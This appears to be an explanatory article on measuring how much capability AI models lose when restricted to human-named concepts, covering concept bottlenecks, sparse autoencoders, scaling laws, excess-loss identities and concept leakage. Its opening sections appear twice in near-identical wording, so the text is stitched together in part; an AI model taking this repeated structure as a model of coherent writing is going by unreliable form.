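# Measuring the capability cost of restricting AI models to human concepts

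## What it means to put a price on human concepts

Neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and chatbots, turn an input into an output through long lists of numbers that nobody wrote and few people can read. One branch of AI research tries to make those numbers understandable by having a network express what it extracts from an input as scores on properties with human names. A doctor or a birdwatcher can check and correct these scores. The network may also perform worse, because it can no longer use information that the properties leave out. Researchers have measured this loss in several ways, and the resulting figures often measure different things.

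### Representations, concepts and bottlenecks

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers and computes a new one, which is the network's representation of the input at that point. Single numbers in the vector rarely have a clear meaning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that one position in the vector often responds strongly to several things that people see as unrelated.

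In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built a neural network that identifies birds, using 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes describing features such as wing color and beak shape. Such a list of attributes is a concept vocabulary, a set of properties that people can name and recognize and that the network must use to express what it represents. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) has a similar list for the same photographs, which includes "hooked seabird beak", "buff wing" and "notched tail".

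An ordinary classifier predicts a bird's species directly from a photograph. The version with a concept bottleneck first turns the photograph into 112 scores, one per attribute, and then predicts the species from those scores alone. If two sparrows differ only in a spot behind the eye, and no attribute covers that spot, the classifier cannot tell them apart, however sharp the photograph is. But a birdwatcher who sees a wrong score for "hooked beak" can correct it and get a new prediction, and Koh and colleagues found that such corrections raised accuracy substantially.

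Many designers soften the restriction by adding a residual channel, a path that carries information from the photograph to the species prediction around the named attributes. Information about the spot behind the eye can then reach the prediction. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, note that models with such a path, which they call a sidechannel, often match unrestricted ones whatever the concept list. In the extreme case they describe, the channel encodes the species itself, and the final layer can ignore the attribute scores for beak and wing entirely. A measured loss of accuracy for a model with a residual channel therefore means little without a measure of how much the model uses the channel. Debot and Marra measure this by replacing the channel's content with a value that does not depend on the input and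 counting how many predictions stay the same.

Researchers define "concept" in different ways. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) start from how people share a concept: they agree on a symbol, such as the word "red", and on the examples it fits, and can go from either to the other. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report from the company Guide Labs, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) pair a variable inside the model with a description that a person can read. Both definitions depend on human understanding. Barez and colleagues instead count any distinct, reusable unit of information as a concept, whether or not it has a natural human description. Much of the lost capability would come from the gap between this wide definition and the narrower ones, because restricting a model to concepts people can name removes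 any others it uses. Restricting it to a fixed list would also remove concepts that people could have named but left out.

### Loss, compute and scaling laws

A natural score for a bird classifier is the share of birds it misidentifies. For language models, researchers mostly use a finer-grained score. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. If the token that came next had probability p, its surprisal is −ln p nats, which is 0.69 nats for a probability of one half and 2.3 nats for one tenth. Logarithms to base 2 give the same quantity in bits. The average surprisal over a long text is the cross-entropy loss, and lower is better.

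*Pythia* is a family of public language models in a range of sizes. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the model with 70 million parameters has a loss of 4.54 nats on a sample of text, equivalent to guessing evenly among about 94 tokens. The model with 6.9 billion parameters has a loss of 2.97 nats, equivalent to guessing evenly among about 19.

Bigger models also take more training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. Compute rises with the size of the model and with the amount of text. When researchers train a series of models and plot loss against compute, the points fall near a smooth curve, and a curve fitted to them is a scaling law. A common form is

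L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−a)

where C is the compute, and A and a are constants that researchers fit to the data. L∞ is the irreducible loss, the level that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. Text is never fully predictable, so this level is above zero. The remainder, A · C^(−a), is the reducible loss, and the exponent a tends to be small. If a were 0.1, halving the reducible loss would take 2^10, or about a thousand, times as much compute. Each further improvement in loss is dearer than the one before.

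Loss on text is a proxy for what people want from a model. Two models with the same average loss can still perform differently on a particular task, such as arithmetic.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A concept bottleneck needs its list in advance. Nobody has a complete list for a large language model, so much of the research on such models looks for structure in a finished one. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the representations of the first. Its encoder turns a representation h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder D rebuilds h as a weighted sum of the few directions whose entries in z are not zero. The directions together form a learned dictionary, and each one is a feature. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimizes

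‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

which is the error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty, of weight λ, on the total size of the entries in z. The penalty keeps the number of active features small. The method works on very large models: the experiments in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) cover GPT-2 small and a series of models up to GPT-4, with the representation taken five-sixths of the way through the network for the GPT-4 series.

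A sparse autoencoder's features are directions with no names attached. To turn a feature into a human concept, someone has to collect the passages on which it is most active, propose a description, and check whether the description predicts where the feature will be active in new text and how the model's output changes when the feature is turned up or down. Software can do part of this work, but it is a separate step from training the autoencoder. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be "non-causal or illusory", and Madsen and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points produced different sets of features. A loss figure for a sparse autoencoder therefore measures how much performance the model loses when restricted to a sparse dictionary. The loss from restricting it to human concepts is probably higher, since one would have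 to discard every feature that nobody could describe correctly.

### Explaining a finished model and training a restricted one

In substitution, we run an existing language model but replace the representation at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The rise in loss measures how much the autoencoder's explanation misses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that substitution raises GPT-2's loss by 0.081 nats, from 3.958, which means the typical probability on the correct token falls by about 8%.

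In matched training, researchers train two models that are as alike as possible, except that one has to work through a concept layer from the start. They don't replace any part of either model. The difference between the finished models shows how much weaker a model is when developers build it with the restriction.

A substitution figure could overstate how much capability a model would lose if it were built to be interpretable from the start. Ordinary training rewards only prediction, so it does not push a model to arrange its representation along lines that people would recognize, and the later layers never have to work from a rebuilt vector. Training under the restriction lets both the representation and the later layers adapt. Koh and colleagues have evidence for this from bird classification. When they tried to read the attributes off an ordinary classifier's representation, with one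 weighted sum per attribute, they got 9.3% of them wrong. In classifiers trained with the bottleneck, the error was between 3.1% and 3.4%. A concept that can barely be recovered from a finished model may therefore be quite easy to train into a new one.

Some of the apparent advantage of training may be spurious, however. Koh and colleagues got their lowest species error with a bottleneck, 19.9%, by training both parts of the network together, with a weight of only 0.01 on predicting the attributes correctly. When they trained the attribute scores separately from the species prediction, the error was about 24%. Joint training allows the scores to shift in whatever way helps the final answer, so a score can carry extra information under its old label, which researchers call concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable that people read as "sports" but that also encodes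 gender.

A substitution figure can also be too low. Imagine that an unrestricted bird classifier picks up a feather texture that separates two sparrows. If someone later names the texture and adds it to the vocabulary, substitution will show almost no loss. But a classifier trained from the beginning on the original 112 attributes would have had no way to use the texture, and so no training signal to find it. Substitution also leaves out the compute and parameters that a concept layer uses during training, which could have gone to the rest of the network.

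I would expect neither effect to dominate in every setting.

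## What it means to put a price on human concepts

Neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and chatbots, turn inputs into outputs using long lists of numbers that nobody wrote and few people can interpret. One branch of AI research tries to make networks easier to understand by having them describe each input as scores on properties that people have names for. A doctor or birdwatcher can check and correct these scores. But the network may perform worse, because it can no longer use information that the list of properties leaves out. Researchers have measured this loss in several ways, and their figures often measure different things.

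### Representations, concepts and bottlenecks

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a new vector of numbers from the one it receives, and this new vector is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Single numbers in the vector rarely have a clear meaning. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, one position in the vector often responds strongly to several things that seem unrelated to people.

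*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that identifies birds, built on 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing color and beak shape. Such a list is a concept vocabulary, a set of properties that people can name and recognize and that the network must use to express what it represents. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) includes a similar list for the same photographs, with entries such as "hooked seabird beak", "buff wing" and "notched tail".

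An ordinary classifier predicts the species directly from the photograph. The version with a concept bottleneck first turns the photograph into 112 scores, one per attribute, and then predicts the species from those scores alone. If two sparrows differ only in a spot behind the eye, and no attribute covers that spot, the classifier cannot tell them apart, however sharp the photograph is. But a birdwatcher who sees a wrong score for "hooked beak" can correct it and get a new prediction. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections raised accuracy substantially.

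Many designers soften the restriction by adding a residual channel, which carries information from the photograph to the species prediction without passing through the named attributes. The model can then use the spot behind the eye. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) reports that models with such a channel, which it calls a sidechannel, often match unrestricted ones whatever the concept list. In the extreme case, the channel encodes the species itself, and the final layer can ignore the scores for beak, wing and every other attribute. The measured loss in capability for a model with a residual channel therefore means little without a measure of how much the model uses the channel. Debot and Marra measure this by replacing the channel's content with a value that does not depend on the input and counting how many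 predictions stay the same.

Definitions of a concept vary. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that people share a concept when they agree on a symbol, such as the word "red", and on the examples it fits, and can go from either to the other. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report from the company Guide Labs, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a variable inside the model paired with a description that a person can read. Both definitions require that people can understand the concept. Barez and colleagues drop that requirement and count any distinct, reusable unit of information as a concept, whether or not it has a natural human description. Much of the lost capability would come from the gap between the wide definition and the narrow ones, because a model restricted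 to nameable concepts loses any it used that people have no word for, as well as any that people could have named but left off the list.

### Loss, compute and scaling laws

A natural score for a bird classifier is the share of birds it misidentifies, but researchers mostly use a finer score for language models. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. If the token that actually came next had probability p, its surprisal is −ln p nats, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 2.3 for one tenth. Logarithms to base 2 give the same quantity in bits. The average surprisal over a long text is the cross-entropy loss, and lower is better.

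Pythia is a family of public language models in a range of sizes. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the model with 70 million adjustable parameters has a loss of 4.54 nats on a sample of text, the same as guessing evenly among about 94 tokens. The model with 6.9 billion parameters has a loss of 2.97 nats, the same as guessing evenly among about 19.

Bigger models also take more training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. Compute rises with the size of the model and with the amount of text. When researchers train a series of models and plot loss against compute, the points fall near a smooth curve, and a curve fitted to them is a scaling law. A common form is

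L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−a)

where C is the compute, and A and a are constants that researchers fit to the data. L∞ is the irreducible loss, the level that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. Text is never fully predictable, so this level is above zero. The remainder, A · C^(−a), is the reducible loss, and the exponent a tends to be small. If a were 0.1, halving the reducible loss would take 2^10, or about a thousand, times as much compute. Each further improvement in loss is dearer than the one before.

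Loss on text is a proxy for what people want from a model. Two models with the same average loss can still differ on a particular task, such as arithmetic.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A concept bottleneck needs its list in advance. Nobody has a complete list for a large language model, so much of the research on such models looks for structure in a finished one. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the representations of the first. Its encoder turns a representation h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder D rebuilds h as a weighted sum of the few directions whose entries in z are not zero. The directions together form a learned dictionary, and each one is a feature. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimizes

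‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

which is the error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty, of weight λ, on the total size of the entries in z. The penalty keeps the number of active features small. Researchers have applied the method to very large models: the experiments in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) cover GPT-2 small and a series of models up to GPT-4, with the representation taken five-sixths of the way through the network for the GPT-4 series.

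The features a sparse autoencoder finds are directions with no names attached. To make a feature into a human concept, someone has to collect the passages on which it is most active, propose a description, and check whether the description predicts where the feature will be active in new text and how the model's output will change when the feature is turned up or down. Software can do part of this work, but it has to be done separately from training the autoencoder. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be "non-causal or illusory", and Madsen and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points produced different sets of features. A loss figure for a sparse autoencoder therefore measures how much performance the model loses when it is restricted to a sparse dictionary. Restricting it to human concepts would probably lose more, since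 every feature that nobody could describe correctly would have to be thrown out.

### Explaining a finished model and training a restricted one

Substitution replaces the representation at one layer of an existing language model with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it, then runs the remaining layers as usual. The rise in loss measures how much the autoencoder's explanation misses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that substitution raises GPT-2's loss by 0.081 nats, from a baseline of 3.958, which means the typical probability on the correct token falls by about 8%.

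In matched training, researchers instead train two models that are as alike as possible, except that one has to work through a concept layer from the start, and then compare them. The difference shows how much weaker a model is when trained under the restriction.

A substitution figure could overstate how much capability an interpretable model would lose. Ordinary training rewards only prediction, so it does not particularly push a model to arrange its representation along lines that people would recognize, and the later layers never learn to work from a rebuilt vector. Training under the restriction lets both the representation and the later layers adapt, so a concept that one can barely recover from a finished model may be quite easy to train into a new one. Koh and colleagues found evidence for this in their bird experiments. When they tried to read the attributes off an ordinary classifier's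 representation, with one weighted sum per attribute, they got 9.3% of them wrong. In classifiers trained with the bottleneck, the error was between 3.1% and 3.4%.

Some of the apparent advantage of training may be spurious, however. Koh and colleagues got their lowest species error with a bottleneck, 19.9%, by training both parts of the network together, with a weight of only 0.01 on predicting the attributes correctly. When they trained the attribute scores without reference to the species, the error was about 24%. Joint training allows the scores to shift in whatever way helps the final answer, so a score can carry extra information under its old label, which researchers call concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable that people read as "sports" but that also encodes gender.

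Substitution can also underestimate the capability lost by restricting a model to human concepts. If an unrestricted bird classifier learns a feather texture that separates two sparrow species, and someone then names the texture and adds it to the vocabulary, substitution will show almost no loss. But a classifier trained from the start on the original 112 attributes could not have used the texture, so it would have had no training signal to find it. Substitution also leaves out the compute and parameters that a concept layer uses during training, which could have gone to the rest of the network.

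### Four choices behind every cost figure

Whichever experiment researchers run, the number they get depends on the restriction, the baseline, the unit, and what they hold equal.

The restriction includes the list of concepts, the layer at which the list applies, whether there is a residual channel, and the kind of computation that may follow the concept scores. Debot and Marra point out that a simple final layer can fail even when the concepts contain everything a task needs. For example, if a species has either a yellow wing or a striped breast but never both, no weighted sum of those two scores will identify it, and it would be a mistake to attribute the failure to the vocabulary.

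A restriction to human concepts can also fail to restrict the model. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) examines bottlenecks that use one linear map from image features to concept scores and another from scores to categories. Two linear maps in a row amount to a single linear map, so with enough concepts the final layer can undo whatever the concept step did. On the image benchmark ImageNet100, such models scored above 85% even when their concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. A model like this could easily show a capability cost near zero, but the result would be meaningless because the concepts don't constrain the model.

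The baseline is the unrestricted model that the restricted one is compared with. Tapli and colleagues use a linear probe, a single layer trained directly on the output of the same image network. Koh and colleagues use a network trained end to end for the task, which misclassifies 17.5% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for their best bottleneck model. Training a linear probe leaves the image network unchanged, so where end-to-end training would do better, the gap to the probe understates the accuracy lost by restricting the model.

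The gap can be expressed in several units. In the bird example, it is 2.4 percentage points of accuracy, or 14% more mistakes. For language models, the simplest unit is excess loss in nats, and GPT-2's excess of 0.081 nats is 2% of its loss. Other studies convert excess loss into a share of loss recovered or an equivalent amount of training compute. Completeness scores measure how much of a model's accuracy above chance can be recovered from concepts alone.

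The easiest of these to overlook is what researchers hold equal. For grading arthritis on a four-level scale from knee X-rays, the joint bottleneck of Koh and colleagues had a smaller typical error than the standard network, 0.418 against 0.441, so using concepts seemed to improve accuracy. But the bottleneck had learned from radiologists' assessments of bone spurs and joint spacing, which the standard network never received. When Koh and colleagues gave the standard network the same labels as an extra training target, without requiring it to base the grade on them, its error fell to 0.425 and most of the bottleneck's advantage disappeared. On the bird task, the same step cut the standard network's error to 16.2%, which widened its lead over the bottleneck from 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points. With language models, the usual candidates are compute, parameters and training text, and a comparison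 that fixes one of them may let the others differ.

### Whether the price grows

Each of these figures applies to models of a particular size, but developers increase training compute with each generation. They might accept a constant loss of capability, but a loss that grew with each generation would push them to drop the restriction just as their models became most capable. Madsen and colleagues describe these alternatives in their scaling study as a fixed offset and a growing penalty.

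The capability cost of the restriction could grow or shrink as models get larger. Larger models may pick up more distinctions that have no names, and a vocabulary fixed in advance would then miss a growing share of what they use. But larger models may also separate the named concepts more cleanly, people can add to the vocabulary, and a concept layer with a fixed list makes up a smaller share of a larger network. Settling the question takes measurements at several model sizes, with the same restriction, the same kind of baseline and the same variables held equal throughout. Even then, the answer can depend on the unit, because the scaling curve flattens and an excess loss that stays constant in nats corresponds to a growing multiple of compute as models get larger.

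## The theory of sufficient concepts and the information they leave out

According to information theory, an ideal model loses nothing by working from concepts alone if they keep everything in the input that bears on the answer. If they leave out some of that information, the model's excess loss equals the amount missing, in bits or nats.

### Entropy and sufficiency

Write X for the input, Y for the correct answer and C for the concept scores. The entropy H(Y) is the average surprisal of someone who knows how often each answer occurs and nothing else:

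H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

With four equally likely answers this comes to 2 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average surprisal of a predictor that is given the input and assigns each answer its true probability. It is zero when the input determines the answer. No predictor can have a lower average surprisal, so H(Y|X) is also the lowest cross-entropy loss any model could reach on the task.

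Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty that comes from learning something: I(Y;C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C). Conditional mutual information is the same drop for someone who already knows something else:

I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C)

Here it measures how much the full input would still help a predictor that already has the concepts.

The idea of sufficiency comes from statistics. Suppose a statistician tosses a coin a hundred times to estimate its bias. The number of heads is a sufficient statistic for the bias, because once she knows it, she learns nothing more about the bias from the order of the tosses. Similarly, concepts C are sufficient for an answer Y when P(Y|X) = P(Y|C) for every input X, or equivalently when I(Y;X|C) = 0.

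Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines a complete set of concepts by this condition, with "close to zero" in place of zero. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, call a set incomplete whenever H(Y|C) > 0. That test is stricter when the input is ambiguous. For example, if a blurred photograph leaves two species equally likely, H(Y|C) is above zero even if the concepts record everything the photograph shows. The definitions agree when the input determines the answer, as Verghese and colleagues assume.

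### The excess-loss identity

An ideal unrestricted predictor has a loss of H(Y|X), and an ideal predictor that sees only the concepts has a loss of H(Y|C). The excess loss is the difference. If the network computes the concepts from the input, anyone who has the input could compute them too, so being told them adds nothing, and H(Y|X) = H(Y|X,C). Therefore

excess loss = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C) = I(Y;X|C)

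For ideal predictors, the excess loss equals the missing information. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only when the concepts are sufficient. Debot and Marra observe that an incomplete concept set makes a performance gap inevitable, and the identity gives its size. More training of the layers after the concepts cannot close the gap, because the missing information never reaches them.

For example, a model might have to name the suit of a playing card from a photograph, with the four suits equally likely. The photograph determines the suit, so an ideal unrestricted model has a loss of zero. If the model is given only the concept "red", it can tell hearts and diamonds from clubs and spades, but within each pair it can only give each suit a probability of one half. Its loss is then 1 bit (0.69 nats), and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The suit carries 2 bits of information, and "red"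 supplies only one. Adding a second concept, "pointed at the top", which is true of diamonds and spades but false of hearts and clubs, would bring the loss back to zero.

### What breaks the equality

Trained predictors are not ideal. A predictor that gives the wrong probabilities pays an average extra surprisal, which is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Espinosa Zarlenga splits the cross-entropy loss in this way, into a conditional entropy and a divergence. If K_C is the divergence of the restricted predictor and K_X that of the unrestricted one, the measured quantity is

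measured excess loss = I(Y;X|C) + K_C − K_X

Suppose the color-only model learned from a small, lopsided sample and gives 90% to one suit in each pair and 10% to the other. Its loss, and so the measured excess, is 1.74 bits, even though only 1 bit is missing. Or suppose the color-only model is ideal, but the unrestricted one gives only 80% to the right suit. The unrestricted loss is then 0.32 bits, and the measured excess is 0.68. Measured excess loss can therefore overestimate or underestimate the missing information.

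Limited training data would usually make the concepts look better than they are. A short list of attributes is easier to learn from than a photograph, so K_X should exceed K_C when there are few training examples and shrink as more are added. A finite test set adds noise to both losses, which matters most when the excess is small.

The equality also needs concepts that come from the input. Annotators may know things that the photograph does not show, and in that case the general formula is

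H(Y|C) − H(Y|X) = I(Y;X|C) − I(Y;C|X)

where the last term is the information that the annotations add to the input. The bird benchmark of Koh and colleagues is an extreme case. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that in their version of the data each species has its own fixed profile of the 112 attributes, so the true attributes determine the species and H(Y|C) is zero. Yet their separately trained bottleneck still misidentified about 24% of the birds. The annotations are sufficient and the scores that the network predicts from photographs are not, so a claim that a vocabulary is sufficient has to specify which of the two it is about.

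### Information that a limited predictor can use

Conditional entropy assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power, and real models fall far short of that. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the limit into the definition. They choose a class of predictors V, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain design, and define the conditional V-entropy as the lowest average surprisal that any member of the class can reach:

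H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[X](Y)

Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since the class may only approach its best value. V-information, or usable information, is the improvement that the input makes possible:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

where H_V(Y) is the best that the class can do with no input. Xu and colleagues require that every class include predictors that ignore the input, so an input can never make the best predictor worse and V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with fixed Gaussian noise, it becomes the share of variance explained, up to a scale factor.

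Under the data processing inequality, no computation on X can raise its ordinary mutual information with Y, but computation can raise V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with any label as its decrypted text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A realistic language classifier can use the decrypted text but can make almost no use of the encrypted version, so decryption creates usable information.

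A concept layer can do the same for a weak reader. Suppose the playing cards lie at random angles in changing light, and V contains only linear classifiers, which can get nothing from the pixels. Their loss on the photographs is the full 2 bits. If they are given the concept "red", computed by a good network, their loss falls to 1 bit, so the layer's measured capability cost is −1 bit. For a reader strong enough to recognize the suit in the photograph, the same layer has a cost of +1 bit. A negative cost can therefore be genuine, but it doesn't show how much a stronger model would lose.

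The capability cost can change between model generations even if the concepts stay the same. As the class V grows, H_V(Y|X) falls toward H(Y|X), but H_V(Y|C) cannot fall below H(Y|C). A fixed vocabulary might therefore reduce a small model's loss, increase a medium model's loss slightly and increase a large model's loss by nearly I(Y;X|C). In the limit of ideal readers, the excess loss would level off at that value.

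An average can also hide which examples the information matters for. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single examples, which can be negative when a model would predict the example better without the input. These scores could identify the inputs for which a concept layer's vocabulary works worst.

The people who read the concepts are limited too. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability relative to a user with a fixed vocabulary and bounded computation. This excludes, for example, a rule that joins a thousand conditions, because nobody could follow it even if every condition had a clear name. On this view, a vocabulary of a million concepts could be sufficient for the model and largely unusable for its overseers. The paper also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability an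 artefact of model design, and reports interpretable language models that match opaque ones. The identity limits that claim. The paper's way around the trade-off involves a residual model, which runs alongside the interpretable one and supplies the missing information. A strict bottleneck with an insufficient vocabulary would still lose that information.

### Charging for the effort of extraction

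V-information sets a hard limit on the predictor, whereas description-length probing allows a complicated predictor but penalizes its complexity. The idea comes from the minimum description length principle, which *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) summarizes as saying that the best explanation of some data is their shortest description.

Voita and Titov (2020) applied minimum description length to probes (*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*). Probes are small classifiers that researchers train on a network's representations to find out what the representations contain. In this setup, a sender and a receiver both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender could use a classifier to transmit the labels in −Σ log₂ p(y|x) bits, the cross-entropy loss summed over the data. But the receiver also needs the classifier, so the sender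 must transmit that too.

Voita and Titov count this cost with two codes. The variational code treats the classifier's weights as uncertain and charges for how far their distribution has to move from an agreed starting point, so weights that need little precision cost little. The online code never sends the weights. The sender transmits a first small block of labels with no model, both sides train the same classifier on it, the sender uses that classifier to encode the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. If there are K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block, the total is

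L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels of block i+1)

where p_i is the classifier trained on the first i blocks. In the experiments, the blocks ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data. A representation with a clear structure gives a short code because the classifier learns it early. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still gives these as the two standard ways to compute code lengths for neural networks.

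The main experiment found differences in code length that accuracy did not show. Voita and Titov trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label about 950,000 words with one of 45 parts of speech. They also made a control task that gave each distinct word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only solve that task by memorizing the vocabulary. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, 96.3% against 93.7%, but the variational code needed 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones. On the next layer, accuracy was 91.9% for the random tags and 97.5% for the real ones, while the code lengths were 470 and 85 kilobits. The online code gave 515 and 96 kilobits for that layer.

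The same method could evaluate a concept layer by using the answers as labels and comparing their code length given the concepts with their code length given the full representation. Like usable information, it could favor the concept layer, since a few clean attributes need a simpler classifier and fewer examples. This advantage shrinks with more data, because the code length due to learning the classifier grows much more slowly than the number of labels, and the total per label approaches the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The method is most useful for comparing concepts when data are scarce, and for large models it probably adds little to excess loss.

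### Estimating the missing bits

Estimating mutual information directly is hard when the variables are images or long vectors. Xu and colleagues explain that classical estimators that make no assumptions about the distributions do not scale to high dimensions, and that newer neural network estimators have other problems. Estimates from contrastive predictive coding cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, so with batches of 256 examples they stop at 8 bits even if the true value is 50 bits. The variance of NWJ, another common estimator, grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information.

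V-information is easier to estimate because the class of predictors is an explicit choice. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the class is not too complex and its log-probabilities are bounded, the estimation error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. The guarantee weakens as the class becomes richer, and large neural networks form a very rich class.

Researchers can often estimate how much information about the answer the concepts leave out without estimating mutual information between images and vectors. When the answer is a label or a token, they train one predictor on the concepts and another on the input. Each predictor's cross-entropy loss on held-out data is, apart from sampling noise, an upper bound on the corresponding conditional entropy. But the difference between the two losses can be larger or smaller than the difference between the two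 entropies. Researchers who train the concept predictor carefully and the input predictor carelessly will underestimate the information left out, and those who do the reverse will overestimate it.

Verghese and colleagues applied this kind of measurement to the bird photographs, using 312 attributes instead of the 112 in Koh's version. They drew 210 sets of 50 attributes, some weighted toward the attributes most useful for telling species apart and some weighted against them. For each set, they trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the true attributes and divided its cross-entropy loss by that of a classifier that used only the species' frequencies. The 80 sets they kept had ratios from 0.597 to 0.863. The 200 species are about equally common, so the total uncertainty about the species is 7.6 bits, of which roughly 4.6 to 6.6 bits remained unexplained.

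Verghese and colleagues caution that the ratio is a probe-based measure, not a literal fraction of information. A more flexible classifier could probably extract more from the same 50 attributes, which would lower every figure. The ratio also compares the concepts against a baseline of no input. To get the excess loss, one would have to subtract any uncertainty that remains given the photographs.

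Still, the ordering of the sets had some value for predicting accuracy. Verghese and colleagues trained three models per set, each with a residual channel of 32 numbers, and average accuracy was about 78%. Models with less complete sets were slightly less accurate, even though the channel could make up for missing attributes. Accuracy fell by 0.19 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the ratio (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.35).

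### Scores that carry more than their names

A yes-or-no concept can supply at most 1 bit, but a concept bottleneck usually passes on a score between 0 and 1, which can carry much more information if it has many decimal places. Suppose the card model scores "red" at 0.9 for hearts, 0.8 for diamonds, 0.2 for clubs and 0.1 for spades. If scores above 0.5 count as yes, "red" is correct for every card. But the final layer can identify the suit from the exact score, so the measured excess loss is zero, even though the concept "red" supplies only 1 of the 2 bits needed.

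This is the leakage described in the previous section, and information theory gives its size. If C is the true concept and Ĉ the score the network computes from the input, then

I(Y;X|C) = I(Y;Ĉ|C) + I(Y;X|Ĉ,C)

The left side is the information that the named concept leaves out. The first term on the right is the part of it that the score carries anyway, and the second is the part still missing. For the cards, the equation becomes 1 = 1 + 0. An experimenter who sees only the model's excess loss measures something close to the last term and may conclude that the vocabulary is sufficient. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage as I(Y;Ĉ|C) and estimates it as the difference between the conditional entropies H(Y|C) and H(Y|Ĉ,C). Adding leakage to the excess loss would give a fairer measure of what the named concepts leave out.

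Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, produced leakage in a small artificial task where a model learned two yes-or-no concepts and then answered whether at least one was true. When they trained the concepts separately and rounded the scores to 0 or 1, the scores for the first concept followed the true values closely, apart from a cluster of uncertain cases near 0.5. When they trained the concepts and the answer together with equal weight, the scores began to vary with the answer and with the other concept. With a weight of 0.01 on the concepts, the scores for the first concept were distributed more like the answer than the concept itself.

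Parisini and colleagues measure this with two scores. One measures how much more information a predicted concept has about the answer than its true value has, and the other measures the extra information that predicted concepts have about each other. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both for four designs, in one training run each. The ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for leakage about the answer. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, scored 0.098, and a probabilistic variant scored 0.108. An energy-based model scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A model can therefore have a low leakage score if it doesn't use its concepts to predict the answer.

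Rounding the scores is the obvious remedy, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an ad hoc information bottleneck. But rounding can also discard legitimate information, because a score of 0.6 for "red" on a badly lit card reflects real doubt about the color. The true capability loss from using the concepts would then lie between the loss measured with raw scores and the loss measured with rounded ones. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) takes a softer approach, limiting the information shared between input and concepts during training, and reports better accuracy on both concepts and classes. Ideal predictors could not gain from having less information, so the improvement must come from the divergence terms, meaning that the concepts became easier to learn from.

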